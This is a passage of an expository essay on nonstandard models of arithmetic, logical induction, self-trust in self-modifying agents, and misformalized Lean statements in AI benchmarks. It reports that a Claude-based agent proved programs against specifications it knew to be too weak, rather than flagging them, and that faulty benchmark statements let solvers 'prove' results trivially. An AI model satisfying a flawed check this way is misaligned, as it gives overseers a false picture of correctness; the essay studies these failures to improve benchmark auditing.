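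However, the theorem does not exclude extra numbers. If both men's symbols stand for the operations of any one nonstandard model of PA, each man's axioms are true, including induction for the joint vocabulary, and the two systems match, extra numbers included. So two people can know that they mean the same thing by "number", but this does not show that they mean the ordinary numbers.

Button and Walsh conclude that internal categoricity cannot defeat Putnam's sceptic, because the theorem does not involve any relation between words and objects. Parsons instead answers the sceptic by what he calls acquiescing in our mother tongue. We use our own words to say that "27" refers to 27, and we do not look for a theory of models to support this. Like Putnam, he therefore denies premise 5. This answer leaves open the worry that each of us might be talking about our own private numbers, which the theorem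 addresses.

Even for this purpose, the theorem has assumptions that someone could reject. Field questions what entitles Kurt to assume that Michael will apply induction to predicates Kurt has introduced. Cheng adds that a pluralist, who holds that conflicting theories of arithmetic can be equally legitimate, need not accept a combined language at all. On a view Lavinia Picollo and Daniel Waxman published in 2025, a sentence's role in a community's practice determines whether it is true. PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA) can then both be true, each in its own language. The view is consistent, but it fits poorly with what Kurt and Michael would do if they met. They could quickly learn each other's words, and would probably think they disagreed about whether PA is consistent.

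More surprisingly, Meadows (2025) proved in *Internal Categoricity and the Generic Multiverse* that a theory can be internally categorical with one list of axioms but not with another list that generates the same theory. His example is a theory by John Steel that describes many universes of sets, linked by forcing, with the continuum hypothesis true in some and false in others. The same is true of PA. If we replace its induction schema with a bare list of PA's theorems, we have no template to apply to Kurt's and Michael's joint vocabulary, and the proof fails. The matching therefore depends on how people intend to extend their axioms to new words, which we cannot infer from the theorems they accept.

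Steel's theory also shows that two copies of a theory can match perfectly and still leave a question open, since the continuum hypothesis is true in some of the theory's universes and false in others. *Corrigendum & Addendum to "Categoricity-like Properties in the First Order Realm"* (2026) describes other recent work, in which Gruza and Łełyk study how matching results of this kind depend on the background theory. They found that the means that suffice for second-, third- and fourth-order arithmetic do not suffice for the corresponding result about set theory.

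### Many universes, many arithmetics

Hamkins describes his multiverse view as Platonism about universes, since he thinks all the universes of sets really exist. Forcing never changes arithmetic, so a multiverse whose universes differ in arithmetic must include models obtained in other ways. Victoria Gitman and Hamkins proved in 2010 that if ZFC is consistent, there is a collection of models of ZFC in which each model has extra, nonstandard whole numbers compared with some other model in the collection. If all universes were like this, no universe would have whole numbers that were standard compared with those of every other universe.

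This shows that the idea is coherent, but it is weak evidence that it is true. Someone who believes in a single universe of sets can accept the theorem and still hold that every model in the collection is unintended, because each contains numbers that are really infinite.

Freire (2019), in *Does Set Theory Really Ground Arithmetic Truth?*, raises a doubt that doesn't depend on the existence of many universes. Set theorists define the standard model of arithmetic by a formula, which picks out different structures in different models of set theory. Freire compares this with measuring time in revolutions around the sun, which gives a definite length only once we have chosen a planet. He then imagines one group of mathematicians choosing new axioms for arithmetic while another chooses axioms for sets. Whatever set theory the second group chose, the first could choose axioms that it cannot interpret.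 If the first group chose at random among the consistent options, the probability of staying within what the set theory can interpret would be zero. We can infer little about mathematical practice from this result, because mathematicians do not choose axioms at random and would treat a conflict between arithmetic and set theory as a sign of error.

In 2020, Jared Warren and Daniel Waxman challenged anyone who thinks that arithmetic is determinate to explain what makes it so, without crediting people with abilities that no computer could have. If a program could generate everything that a community is disposed to accept, and its output is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem that output leaves some arithmetical sentence undecided, and nothing in the community's use of language seems to settle it. The challenge does not rely on unintended models, and the usual complaints about "just more theory"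 do not apply to it. Field's and Horsten's proposals are relevant because both hold that the world contributes something that speakers' dispositions do not contain.

Cheng thinks that we can have good reasons to choose between two extensions of PA even without a proof that they are about a unique structure. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency and is no stronger than PA, in the sense that PA can interpret it. PA + Con(PA) is stronger, and is the natural first step in the series of increasingly strong theories that mathematicians use. The reasons become less secure for some sentences that Harvey Friedman discovered, whose proofs require axioms about very large infinite sets. Cheng argues that the case for choosing one side on these sentences is only as good as the case for such axioms.

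### Doubting "finite" while relying on it

If "finite" has no determinate meaning, neither do "formula", "proof" and "consistent", since formulas and proofs are finite sequences. PA has one induction axiom for each formula, so its axioms also become indeterminate, and therefore so do its models. Button and Walsh credit this objection to Timothy Bays, among others. The sceptic uses first-order model theory to argue that the numbers are not unique, but we need to understand "finite" to understand that theory.

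Robert Black made a similar point in 2006 on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Another member had asked how we know that the number of hadrons (particles such as protons) in the universe isn't nonstandard. Black replied that anyone who doubts whether "finite" is determinate cannot raise this question, because they will not understand "nonstandard" either. Sazonov (2006), in *First-order arithmetical truth/the intended model of arithmetic*, answered that "standard" was the word he couldn't understand. He starts from "feasible" numbers, where the successor of a feasible number is also feasible but not every number is. This lets him explain "nonstandard" without using "finite", but he must forbid induction on "feasible", and Parsons and McGee reject that kind of restriction.

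The sceptic has a better reply, which is that she is only borrowing her opponent's notion of "finite" for the sake of argument. If "finite" is determinate, then model theory is legitimate, and Putnam's premises imply that nothing could make "finite" determinate. This is a fair way to argue, but it shows only that the premises and the claim that "finite" is determinate cannot all be true. To reach scepticism, she must be more confident of all five premises than of her understanding of "finite string", even though she relies on that understanding to support premise 3.

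She might try to doubt arithmetic without doubting syntax. Justin Clarke-Doane once suggested that we may add either φ or ¬φ to our arithmetic, provided the result proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this check". This condition keeps facts about consistency fixed. Berry reports that Clarke-Doane has since given up this view and now thinks every arithmetical question has a definite answer.

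The view is hard to maintain because the numerals 0, S0, SS0 and so on are finite strings. If "finite string" has a determinate meaning, so does "numeral", and we can define addition and multiplication on the numerals. Every arithmetical sentence is then determinately true or false of them. The sceptic could avoid this by saying that "finite string" has several acceptable meanings, which agree about which theories are consistent but disagree about other arithmetical questions. She would then have to explain why they agree on exactly the facts about consistency.

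A radical pluralist, who accepts every consistent theory of arithmetic as legitimate, has a related problem. Cheng points out that to show that PA + Con(PA) and PA + ¬Con(PA) are both consistent, we need PA to be 1-consistent, whereas Picollo and Waxman claim that its consistency is enough. The 1-consistency of PA implies Con(PA), so anyone who vouches for the consistency of both theories has already accepted one of them, PA + Con(PA). Cheng replies on the pluralist's behalf that she need not vouch for either, because she claims only that a theory is legitimate if it is consistent. Cheng thinks this criterion is neutral between the two theories.

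But consistency is not a neutral criterion. PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that every theory containing PA is inconsistent, including itself, so someone who relied on it to judge consistency would find neither theory legitimate. To accept PA + ¬Con(PA) as legitimate, the pluralist has to judge its consistency by the ordinary meaning of "finite proof".

The remaining option is to extend the doubt to syntax, as in View W. This is not self-contradictory, so the objection makes scepticism harder to accept but does not refute it. The sceptic must accept that it can be indeterminate whether a theory is consistent, even when its axioms fit on a page. She also can no longer cite the existence of nonstandard models as an established fact in support of her view, because she now doubts the meaning of "model of PA" too.

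## How does a reasoning machine treat the extra numbers?

Doubts about what "finite" means become practical when someone who builds a reasoning machine asks whether it would act differently if its logic excluded the extra numbers. The defender in *Second-Order Logic* asks which logic an artificial intelligence should think in because he cares about what the AI would then do in the physical world.

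### Which logic should an AI use?

A first-order theory of objects and collections yields the same proofs as second-order logic, so the choice between them makes no difference to what a machine can prove. The defender first suggests that the choice affects learning. Suppose an AI notices that, for many properties, if the property holds at one time and carries over from each moment to the next, it holds at all later times. If the AI can only frame hypotheses about one formula at a time, each induction axiom is a separate conjecture that needs its own evidence. If it has a variable for properties, it can adopt induction as one finite hypothesis. He grants that a learning method that gives weight to infinite lists of axioms could also adopt all the induction axioms together.

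A commenter on the dialogue points out another practical difference. In an ordinary first-order theory, we can prove nothing substantial about a new predicate until we add an axiom that mentions it. In a theory with collections, an axiom about all collections applies to the new predicate as soon as comprehension supplies the matching collection. This helps a machine that keeps learning new words, but the advantage comes from the form of the axioms and is also available under Henkin semantics.

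The defender also proposes that an AI should act as if only the smallest possible numbers ever appear in physics. Once such an AI thought ZFC was consistent, it would expect never to see a machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC halt. He admits he does not know how to formalize this. The sceptic suspects that any formal version would look like believing that one lives in a universe of first-order set theory. ZFC proves that every consistent first-order theory has a model that is a set. A machine reasoning in ZFC therefore treats the models of other theories as sets in its own universe, and it can prove that none of them has fewer numbers than its own universe does.

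Another commenter separates the language an AI reasons in from the structure it thinks the world has, which seems right. An AI could use first-order set theory to consider the hypothesis that time is endless and contains only standard moments, much as mathematicians do. It would still have to decide how confident to be in sentences that its axioms leave undecided, and for that it needs probabilities.

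### Weighing complete theories

An assignment of probabilities to sentences is coherent if it amounts to a weighting of complete, consistent theories. The weights add up to 1, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the theories that contain it. For example, if the theories containing Con(PA) have a total weight of 0.9, then Con(PA) has probability 0.9 and ¬Con(PA) has probability 0.1. Theorems therefore have probability 1, and if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A.

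A machine that accepts PA gives weight only to complete theories that contain PA. Only one of these, true arithmetic, is true of the ordinary numbers. Others contain ¬Con(PA) and have only nonstandard models. Ideally the machine would give those no weight, but it is hard to see how it could recognize them all.

Abram Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) describes a way to generate theories at random. We draw sentences one after another, with short sentences more likely, and discard any that contradicts those already chosen. A program can approximate the resulting probabilities because a search through proofs eventually finds every contradiction. But if we start with PA and first draw ¬Con(PA), the search never finds a contradiction, provided PA is consistent, so ¬Con(PA) keeps a positive probability forever. Likewise, if Goldbach's conjecture is true but PA cannot prove it, the probability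 of a counterexample never falls to zero, however many even numbers we test.

A preference for simple hypotheses would do little to exclude nonstandard numbers here, because the machine compares theories, and PA + ¬Con(PA) is only one sentence longer than PA. If the hypotheses were instead programs for adding and multiplying, Tennenbaum's theorem would exclude the nonstandard models of PA completely.

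A more direct remedy is to let "some number fails" draw its probability only from particular numbers. As the machine checks 0, 1, 2 and so on and they all pass, that source dries up. The logician Haim Gaifman stated the corresponding condition in 1964:

P(∀x φ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(0) ∧ φ(1) ∧ … ∧ φ(n))

The condition assumes that every object has a name, as the standard numbers do. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, adopt it so that a reasoner can confirm general hypotheses from instances. They prove that some assignments satisfy this and their other requirements.

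If a machine accepts PA, the Gaifman condition acts like the ω-rule and requires the machine to assign probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, so no program can compute these probabilities.

### The price of learning from instances

A program could revise its probability estimates forever, as long as each one settles to a limit. For Goldbach's conjecture, we might set the probability of a counterexample at 1/N after N even numbers have passed the check, and at 1 if one fails. The estimate then approaches the truth either way. Could a program do this for every sentence of the form "every number passes this check" while keeping its limiting probabilities coherent?

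Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that such a program would make mistakes about more complex sentences. Their title states the result: *Computable probability distributions which converge on believing true Π1 sentences will disbelieve true Π2 sentences*. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that the pair passes this check". One example is the twin prime conjecture, that above every n there are two primes that differ by 2.

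To see why, suppose a program's limiting probabilities are coherent and give probability 1 to every theorem of PA and every true "every number passes" sentence. If a Π₂ sentence is false, there is some n for which no m works. "No m works for this n" is then a true "every number passes" sentence, so it has probability 1. Because it contradicts the Π₂ sentence, the Π₂ sentence has limiting probability 0.

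By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D that is provably equivalent to:

For every n, there is a time after n at which the program gives D a probability below 1/100.

This is a Π₂ sentence, because we can check the program's estimate at any given time by running it. If D were false, the estimate would stay at 1/100 or above from some time on. But false Π₂ sentences have limiting probability 0, so D must be true. The estimate therefore falls below 1/100 infinitely often, and its limit is at most 1/100. The same argument works with any positive fraction in place of 1/100.

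So the program ends up assigning a low probability to a true sentence. It also violates the Gaifman condition. For each n, running the program until a suitable time arrives yields a PA proof that such a time exists, so each finite conjunction of instances has probability 1, but D has probability at most 1/100. Therefore no program can meet the condition, even in the limit.

### Logical induction

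*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives up on certainty about every true "every number passes" sentence. It describes a program that sets prices for sentences each day, as if in a market, while another program lists the theorems of a theory such as PA. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true, so we can read its price as a probability. The prices form a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy can exploit them. A trader exploits the prices if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means consistent with the theorems listed so far.

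The paper derives many other properties from this one requirement. Each price approaches a limit, the limiting prices are coherent, and each theorem's price approaches 1. The market also learns patterns among theorems before anyone has proved them. If a quick program can write out a theorem for each day, the nth theorem's price on day n approaches 1 as n grows.

If PA is consistent, then for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" is true for each n, and PA can prove it by checking every proof up to that length. The check might take far longer than the age of the universe, but the sentence is short, because we can write f(n) as a formula without calculating its value. The probability that a logical inductor gives the sentence on day n therefore approaches 1, so the inductor comes to expect no contradiction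 within any length that a program can specify.

Its limiting probability for Con(PA) is nevertheless below 1. If PA is consistent, then by Gödel's second theorem it does not prove Con(PA), so it does not refute ¬Con(PA). ¬Con(PA) therefore has a positive limiting probability, because the paper's non-dogmatism theorem shows that every sentence PA does not refute has one.

A simple trading strategy shows why non-dogmatism holds. Suppose the price of ¬Con(PA) approached 0. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 1/2 dollar, another when it fell below 1/4, another below 1/8, and so on. The trader would spend at most a dollar in total and collect an unlimited number of shares. Since PA never refutes ¬Con(PA), it would always remain possible, as far as the listed theorems show, that every share will pay a dollar. The trader would thus exploit the market, which a logical inductor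 does not allow. (The published proof uses a smoother strategy, because traders have to respond continuously to prices.)

For each standard n, the limiting probability of a contradiction of length n or less is 0. The remaining probability therefore belongs to theories in which a contradiction exists but is longer than 0, 1, 2 and so on. The same conditions produced the extra number c in the compactness proof, and such theories have only nonstandard models.

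If we run the market on the theorems of ZFC instead, the price of ¬Con(PA) falls to 0, because ZFC proves that PA is consistent. But if ZFC is consistent, ¬Con(ZFC) keeps a positive price, and each stronger theory likewise moves the problem to another sentence.

Some readers of *Second-Order Logic* questioned whether "this machine never halts" is a prediction at all, since nobody could observe a machine running forever. One reply was that it summarizes infinitely many testable predictions, one for each step. A logical inductor comes to accept all of those predictions without ever becoming certain of the summary. The remaining doubt hardly matters for an agent whose goals concern events before some date, but it can matter a great deal if the goal is for something to happen eventually.

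### An agent that always waits

Yudkowsky described such a case in *The Procrastination Paradox* (2013). An agent's goal is to press a button at least once, at any time. At each step it prefers to wait, but only if it can prove that it will press the button later. If a long search finds no such proof, it presses the button.

Suppose the agent also accepts that whatever it proves at later steps is true. At step 0 it can reason: "At step 1 I will either press the button or have a proof that I will press it later. If I have a proof, its conclusion is true. Either way I will press the button after step 0, so I can wait." It can reason the same way at every later step. It therefore always waits and never presses the button, although at every step it has a proof that it will.

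An agent would need some confidence of this kind to replace its own program with a better one. It cannot check in advance everything the new program will prove, so it needs general reasons to think the proofs will be correct. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if a theory containing PA proves "if this theory proves A, then A", it also proves A. A theory that proved this implication for every sentence A would therefore prove 0 = 1.

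One way around Löb's theorem is to use a different theory at each step, T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which contains PA and proves that the theorems of the next one are true. The agent still waits forever, because at each step n it proves in Tₙ that it will press the button later. The proof is that at step n + 1 the agent will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that it will press it later still, and Tₙ proves that the theorems of Tₙ₊₁ are true.

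"The agent will press the button after step n" has the form "some number passes this check", since we can run the agent to see what it does at any step. It is false, but Tₙ proves it, so the ordinary numbers are not a model of Tₙ. If Tₙ is consistent, all its models are nonstandard, and in each of them the agent presses the button at a nonstandard step. Yudkowsky credits Marcello Herreshoff, Benya Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong with the general theorem that the theories in any such infinite sequence have only nonstandard models.

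Sequences of this kind can be consistent. Let Tₙ consist of PA and, for each arithmetical sentence A, the axiom:

If no number up to n codes a contradiction from ZFC, and Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A.

Assume that ZFC is consistent. For each standard n, PA can check that no number up to n codes a contradiction from ZFC, so Tₙ proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves A, then A. To see that T₀ is consistent, take a model of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), and let e be the smallest number in it that codes a contradiction from ZFC. This e is nonstandard. In the model, the new axioms of Tₑ are trivially true because their condition is false, so all the theorems of Tₑ are true of the model's numbers. That makes the axioms of Tₑ₋₁ true, then those of Tₑ₋₂, and so on down to T₀. The chain of theories stops at e in the model, although it seems endless from outside.

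So the agent can reason without contradiction and still fail completely. Checking that its theories are consistent would not help, because they are wrong about what happens at ordinary times.

### Attempts to repair self-trust

The obvious repair is to use only finitely many theories. The last one is PA, the one before it adds that PA's theorems are true, and so on back to the first. All of these theories are true of the ordinary numbers, so the agent never falsely proves that it will press the button. But each theory is weaker than the one before, and an agent that has reached the last one can no longer justify handing over to a successor that uses the same theory. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, present this as a dilemma in which simple approaches either let an agent put off an important task forever or stop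 it from approving changes to itself that are obviously safe.

Fallenstein proposed a partial solution called parametric polymorphism. In a simple version, we add a constant κ to the language of PA and form a theory K with the following axiom for each formula A(x):

If κ > 0 and K proves A(κ), then A(κ − 1).

Here the agent can use the same theory at every step. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so all of K's theorems are true. The axioms are then true when κ is 1, and so on. The ordinary numbers therefore satisfy K with any standard number as κ, whereas no standard number can serve as c in the compactness proof.

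This works well when the goal is to avoid something. Suppose an agent acts only when K proves that nothing bad will happen for κ steps. At the next step it will again have a proof covering κ steps, and the axiom lets it rely on κ − 1 of them. It can check the present step directly, which brings the total back to κ. K's theorems are true whichever standard number κ is, so nothing bad happens at any standard time.

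The button is different because the condition becomes harder to satisfy with each step the agent looks ahead. If the agent has a proof at step n + 1 that it will press the button later if κ is positive, the axiom lets it conclude only that it will press the button later if κ − 1 is positive. The argument for waiting therefore no longer works. The agent presses the button at some standard step, because K cannot prove a false sentence about the button.

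In *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar (2015) added a reflection principle, of the form "if A is provable, then A", to a working proof checker by assuming that a certain very large infinite set exists. In a document from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, researchers on the project argue that the work shows useful reflection is possible in practice, although Gödel's theorems rule it out in full generality. They also report that the follow-up work ran into many practical problems and that the proof checker needed further development.

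Another approach replaces proof with probability. Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013) showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* that a coherent probability assignment P can describe its own values to any finite precision. If P(A) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(A) lies strictly between a and b". This comes close to what Tarski's theorem forbids, but the extra numbers reappear in the remaining imprecision.

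Let A be a sentence equivalent to "P(A) < 1". If P(A) were below 1, it would lie below some fraction smaller than 1. P would then assign probability 1 to "P(A) < 1", and so to A, a contradiction. So P(A) = 1, and P therefore assigns probability 1 to "P(A) < 1". It also assigns probability 1 to "P(A) > 0.9", "P(A) > 0.99" and so on. In every theory with positive weight, the gap between P(A) and 1 is therefore positive but smaller than 1/n for every standard n. Such theories have only nonstandard models, because some number must be larger than 1 divided by the gap.

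Logical inductors have a more limited kind of self-trust. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will give a sentence A a probability above 90 per cent on some later day, then under that supposition it now gives A a probability of about 90 per cent or more. This gives it a reason to rely on its later beliefs without assuming that all of them are true. But an agent that waits whenever it gives a high probability to "I will press the button eventually" could still wait forever, as far as these theorems show, because PA might never refute that sentence.

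A deadline avoids the problem. If the goal is to press the button by step 1,000, whether the agent does so has the same answer in every model of PA, and the agent can't put the task off past step 1,000. The deadline can also move. Suppose the agent waits at step n only if its logical inductor assigns a probability above 1/2 to "I will press the button by step f(n)", for some computable f. If the agent never pressed the button, these sentences would all be false, PA would refute each one, and their probabilities would approach 0. Once a probability fell below 1/2, the agent would stop waiting, so it must press the button at some ordinary step.

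## Where do formal specifications miss what their authors meant?

The waiting agent relied on theories that are true only if time contains extra steps after all the ordinary ones. The usual rules for proving programs correct also allow such steps. These rules, called Hoare logic after the computer scientist Tony Hoare, derive statements of the form {P} S {Q}, which mean that if the program S starts in a state where P is true and later stops, Q is true when it stops. *Nonstandard Axiomatic Semantics* (Cousot, 2026) shows that the rules also fit executions that never start and executions that continue after infinitely many steps.

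### A loop with no first step

The ambiguity comes from the rule for loops. The loop "while B do S" repeats S as long as the condition B is true. To prove something about it, we look for an invariant, which is a condition P that the body S preserves:

If {P and B} S {P}, then {P} while B do S {P and not B}.

For example, the loop "while x < 0 do x := x + 1" keeps adding 1 to an integer x until x is no longer negative. Let P be x ≤ 0. If x is negative, then x + 1 ≤ 0, so the body preserves P. By the rule, if x ≤ 0 at the start and the loop stops, then at the end x ≤ 0 and x is not negative, so x is 0.

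An ordinary execution from −3 goes through −3, −2, −1 and 0. Cousot adds the execution …, −3, −2, −1, 0, which has a last step but no first one. Each step follows the program and P is true throughout, so this execution meets every condition in the loop rule. For "while true do x := x + 1", he also allows 0, 1, 2, … followed by an endless row …, −1′, 0′, 1′, …, in which each value is again one more than the one before. His executions contain only finitely many such rows, which is enough for the successor axioms but not for PA, whose nonstandard models have infinitely many.

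Cousot proves that adding these executions does not change which statements {P} S {Q} are true. If we cut the execution …, −2, −1, 0 at any point, the part after the cut is an ordinary execution that stops, so whatever Hoare logic proves about ordinary executions holds from that point on. Existing correctness proofs therefore remain valid, but the result undermines the popular claim that the rules define what a program means, since they do not determine which executions the program has.

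Cousot excludes the extra executions with two further proof obligations, which extend a method Donald Knuth used to prove that loops stop. The first, for executions that run forward, requires each step to have a finite count that starts at 0 and rises by 1 with each pass through the loop. An endless row fails because we can go back through its steps forever, and a finite count cannot keep falling forever. The second, for executions that end, requires a finite bound from which we can count down the remaining passes to 0. The execution …, −2, −1, 0 has no such bound, because the further back we go, the more passes remain.

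A proof explicitly about ordinary executions doesn't need to check either obligation, because ordinary executions always meet both. In Event-B, a method for specifying systems, that assumption is explicit. Whether or not the assumption is stated, the notion of a finite count comes from outside Hoare's rules. If we wrote the obligations as first-order axioms about sets, a nonstandard number of passes would count as finite in some nonstandard model of those axioms.

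Real computers do start their programs, so this ambiguity is unlikely to cause a fault in working software. Specifications more often go wrong because a sentence has an unintended meaning in the intended structure itself.

### A false statement about subtraction

Lean is a language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that each proof establishes its formal statement, but it does not check whether the statement means what its author intended. A formal statement that does not is called a misformalization.

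Suppose someone wants to express in Lean that subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 gives the number back:

for every natural number n, (n − 1) + 1 = n

The statement that (n − 1) + 1 = n for every natural number n is false in Lean. A Lean function must return a value of its declared type for every input, and no natural number is one less than 0. Lean's developers therefore defined subtraction on the natural numbers to stop at 0, so 0 − 1 = 0. When n is 0, the left side is 0 + 1, which is 1, and the right side is 0. The author can repair the statement by adding the condition n > 0 or by using integers.

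The counterexample is 0. With subtraction defined this way, (0 − 1) + 1 is 1 in every model of arithmetic, so the error doesn't depend on nonstandard numbers. The axioms also decide the sentence, since Lean can refute it in one line.

Other conventions cause similar trouble. In Lean, dividing by 0 gives 0, and so does taking the square root of −1, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) note in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a Google DeepMind collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, gives another example. Suppose a problem asks for the value of 1 / 2 × 2 and leaves a blank for the answer. Lean infers the type of number from both sides of the equation, including the answer. The rational number 1 is then correct, but so is the natural number 0, because division of natural numbers rounds down, so 1 / 2 is 0. To prevent this, the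 collection's contributors declare the type of the answer in advance.

A slip can also leave a statement with no content. An early version of a problem in CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, described N as the smallest period of a string of letters by requiring that no smaller number be a period. But shifting a string by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period, and no positive N can meet the requirement. The hypotheses therefore had no model, and any conclusion followed from them.

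### Programs that meet the wrong specification

Specifications of programs contain similar errors. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found many when they audited CLEVER, a set of 161 programming exercises for testing AI systems. They wanted to see how well current systems can verify programs and how reliably such exercises measure this. Each exercise has an English description and a human-written reference specification in Lean. The AI system writes its own specification from the description and tries to prove it logically equivalent to the reference. (CLEVER calls this equivalence "isomorphism", but it is not a matching between structures.) The system also writes a program and tries to prove that the program satisfies the reference.

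Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents on all the exercises, based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. An agent that could not prove an equivalence could report that one of the specifications was wrong, or that both were reasonable readings of the description. It had to support either claim with an argument or a counterexample. The researchers combined the reports from three runs of the Claude agent and sent them to CLEVER's authors, who reviewed and accepted every finding. By this count, 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong.

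Of these 80 exercises, 48 have a fault in how the author encoded the requirement in Lean, and 34 have a fault in the requirement itself. Exercises 130 and 139 have both kinds and are counted twice. The table gives a finer breakdown, and its rows add up to 85 because five exercises have two types of fault each.

| Fault | Kind | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong interpretation of the task | Requirement | 21 |
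| "And" in place of "if … then" | Lean encoding | 15 |
| Missing parentheses | Lean encoding | 12 |
| Missing constraint | Requirement | 8 |
| Impossible demand for some inputs | Lean encoding | 7 |
| Subtraction or division of natural numbers | Lean encoding | 4 |
| Default values beyond the end of a list | Lean encoding | 4 |
| Missing special case | Requirement | 4 |
| Confusion between types of number | Lean encoding | 3 |
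| An "or" that is trivially true | Lean encoding | 3 |
| A "there is" that is trivially true | Lean encoding | 2 |
| Unnecessary constraint | Requirement | 2 |

In one exercise about remainders, the reference specification uses "and" where it should use "if". It requires that the divisor p be positive and that the answer be correct, which no program can achieve when p is 0. It should have required the correct answer if p is positive. Other references state the wrong requirement. One specifies decryption instead of encryption, and another specifies the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest.

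The count of 80 faults depends partly on judgement. In one exercise about swapping upper and lower case, the reference requires each output letter to have the opposite case but doesn't require it to be the same letter. Sosso and colleagues count this as a fault, although they also call it a defensible reading of the description. Still, the other two agents between them also faulted the reference in 77 of 81 exercises (the 80, plus one with a faulty auxiliary definition). GPT-5.4 flagged eight more references that the audit treats as sound.

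At the proof stage, the Claude agent blamed the faulty specification in only 44 of the 81 exercises. In 34 others, it wrote a program and proved that the program satisfied the specification, which it could read while writing the program. It did this in 13 of the 17 exercises where the fault made the specification too weak, compared with 21 of the other 64. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so a successful proof is poor evidence that the specification is right.

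In 13 other exercises, the reference was sound but the English description allowed other readings. One requires the program to return a root of a polynomial as a fraction. But x³ + 2 has a real root and none that is a fraction, so the reference accepts an approximate root within a fixed tolerance. This tolerance is not in the description. The agents' specifications all required an exact root, so no program could satisfy them for every polynomial.

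Two exercises have a different problem, which is that proving a program correct would essentially require proving something nobody knows how to prove. For one exercise it is the Collatz conjecture, and for the other it is that there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers.

### Errors in mathematical statements

The Google DeepMind collection contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research problems. *Formal Conjectures* classifies the 291 misformalizations that contributors have fixed so far by where each error arose:

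- In the translation (252): the original statement was clear, but the person or program translating it made a mistake. In 140 cases the mistake was to misrepresent the statement, for instance by dropping a hypothesis. In 103 it was to overlook how Lean represents numbers or other objects, and in 9 to misjudge Lean's syntax.
- In an unstated convention (23): the original relied on something that experts would take for granted, such as "for all sufficiently large N".
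- In the source (16): the original text was not what its author intended, usually because a typing error had spread through the literature.

One of the translation errors was in a definition of polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. It required the coefficient of xⁱ to be odd for every i. In Lean every polynomial has a coefficient for every i, but those above its degree are 0, which is even. So no polynomial satisfied the definition.

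These counts include only the errors people found, so they don't measure what share of the statements are wrong. An audit of 100 statements from a frozen version gives a better estimate. It found 14 that did not match their sources, which the auditors treat as a minimum. Seven of the 14 differed slightly in meaning from the intended problem but were at least as hard to prove, four were unprovable, and three were too weak. Only half of the 100 were research-level results, and the rest were textbook results, tests and supporting facts, so the error rate for research problems could be higher.

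In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked miniF2F, an older collection of 488 problems, mostly from mathematics competitions. They compared the English and Lean versions by hand, found discrepancies in more than half, and corrected over 300 Lean statements. Sixteen problems were unprovable as stated. In 81 others, the Lean version was much easier than the original, for example because the translator had changed the goal or added a helpful assumption. When Ospanov and colleagues restored the intended difficulty of the 45 such problems in the test set, the success rate of one AI system, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, fell from 82 to 60 per cent.

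Ammanamanchi and colleagues used programs, rather than manual checks, to look for defects in 13 versions of five collections, including two versions of the corrected miniF2F. They obtained 4,833 warnings, and for 398 of these a program could certify the defect, for example with a counterexample. Several versions contain copies of the same problems, and many of the uncertified warnings are false alarms, so neither figure is an error rate. Half of the certified defects also have a single cause, which is that many statements in one collection, ProverBench, were declared as axioms, so a solver could "prove" such a statement by citing it.

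Errors that make problems impossible lower test scores, while errors that make them easy raise scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements and gave two AI systems both versions. Neither system solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other two. When a collection contains both kinds of error, their effects can partly cancel out, so a plausible overall score does not show that its statements are accurate.

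### Who wrote the statement?

The wording of a formal statement matters even more when people rely on a machine to check the proof of a new result. OpenAI recently announced a proof, accompanied by a Lean proof, that solutions of the forced three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, can break down in finite time. This would establish two of the four alternatives in the official description of the Clay Millennium Prize problem. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean theorem is the collection's own statement of the problem, with changes only to technical details such as notation and imported files.

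This makes it unlikely that OpenAI adjusted the statement to suit its proof, but it does not establish that the statement faithfully translates the official problem. The collection's maintainers require human reviewers with expertise in Lean and the relevant mathematics to check every contribution, but at least 14 of the 100 statements in the audit were unfaithful. A reader can check the Navier–Stokes statement by comparing it and the definitions it uses with the official text, which is much less work than reading the proof.

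In an earlier result from the same collection, Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, to prove a statement of Erdős Problem 124. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the statement contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but that Aristotle's proof did not need it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the version Aristotle solved was weaker than Erdős had intended, and that nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Both accounts can be true if the statement had two separate faults, but neither mentions a second one. Either way, a correct proof of the formal statement did not settle whether Aristotle had solved Erdős's problem.

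### Searching for counterexamples

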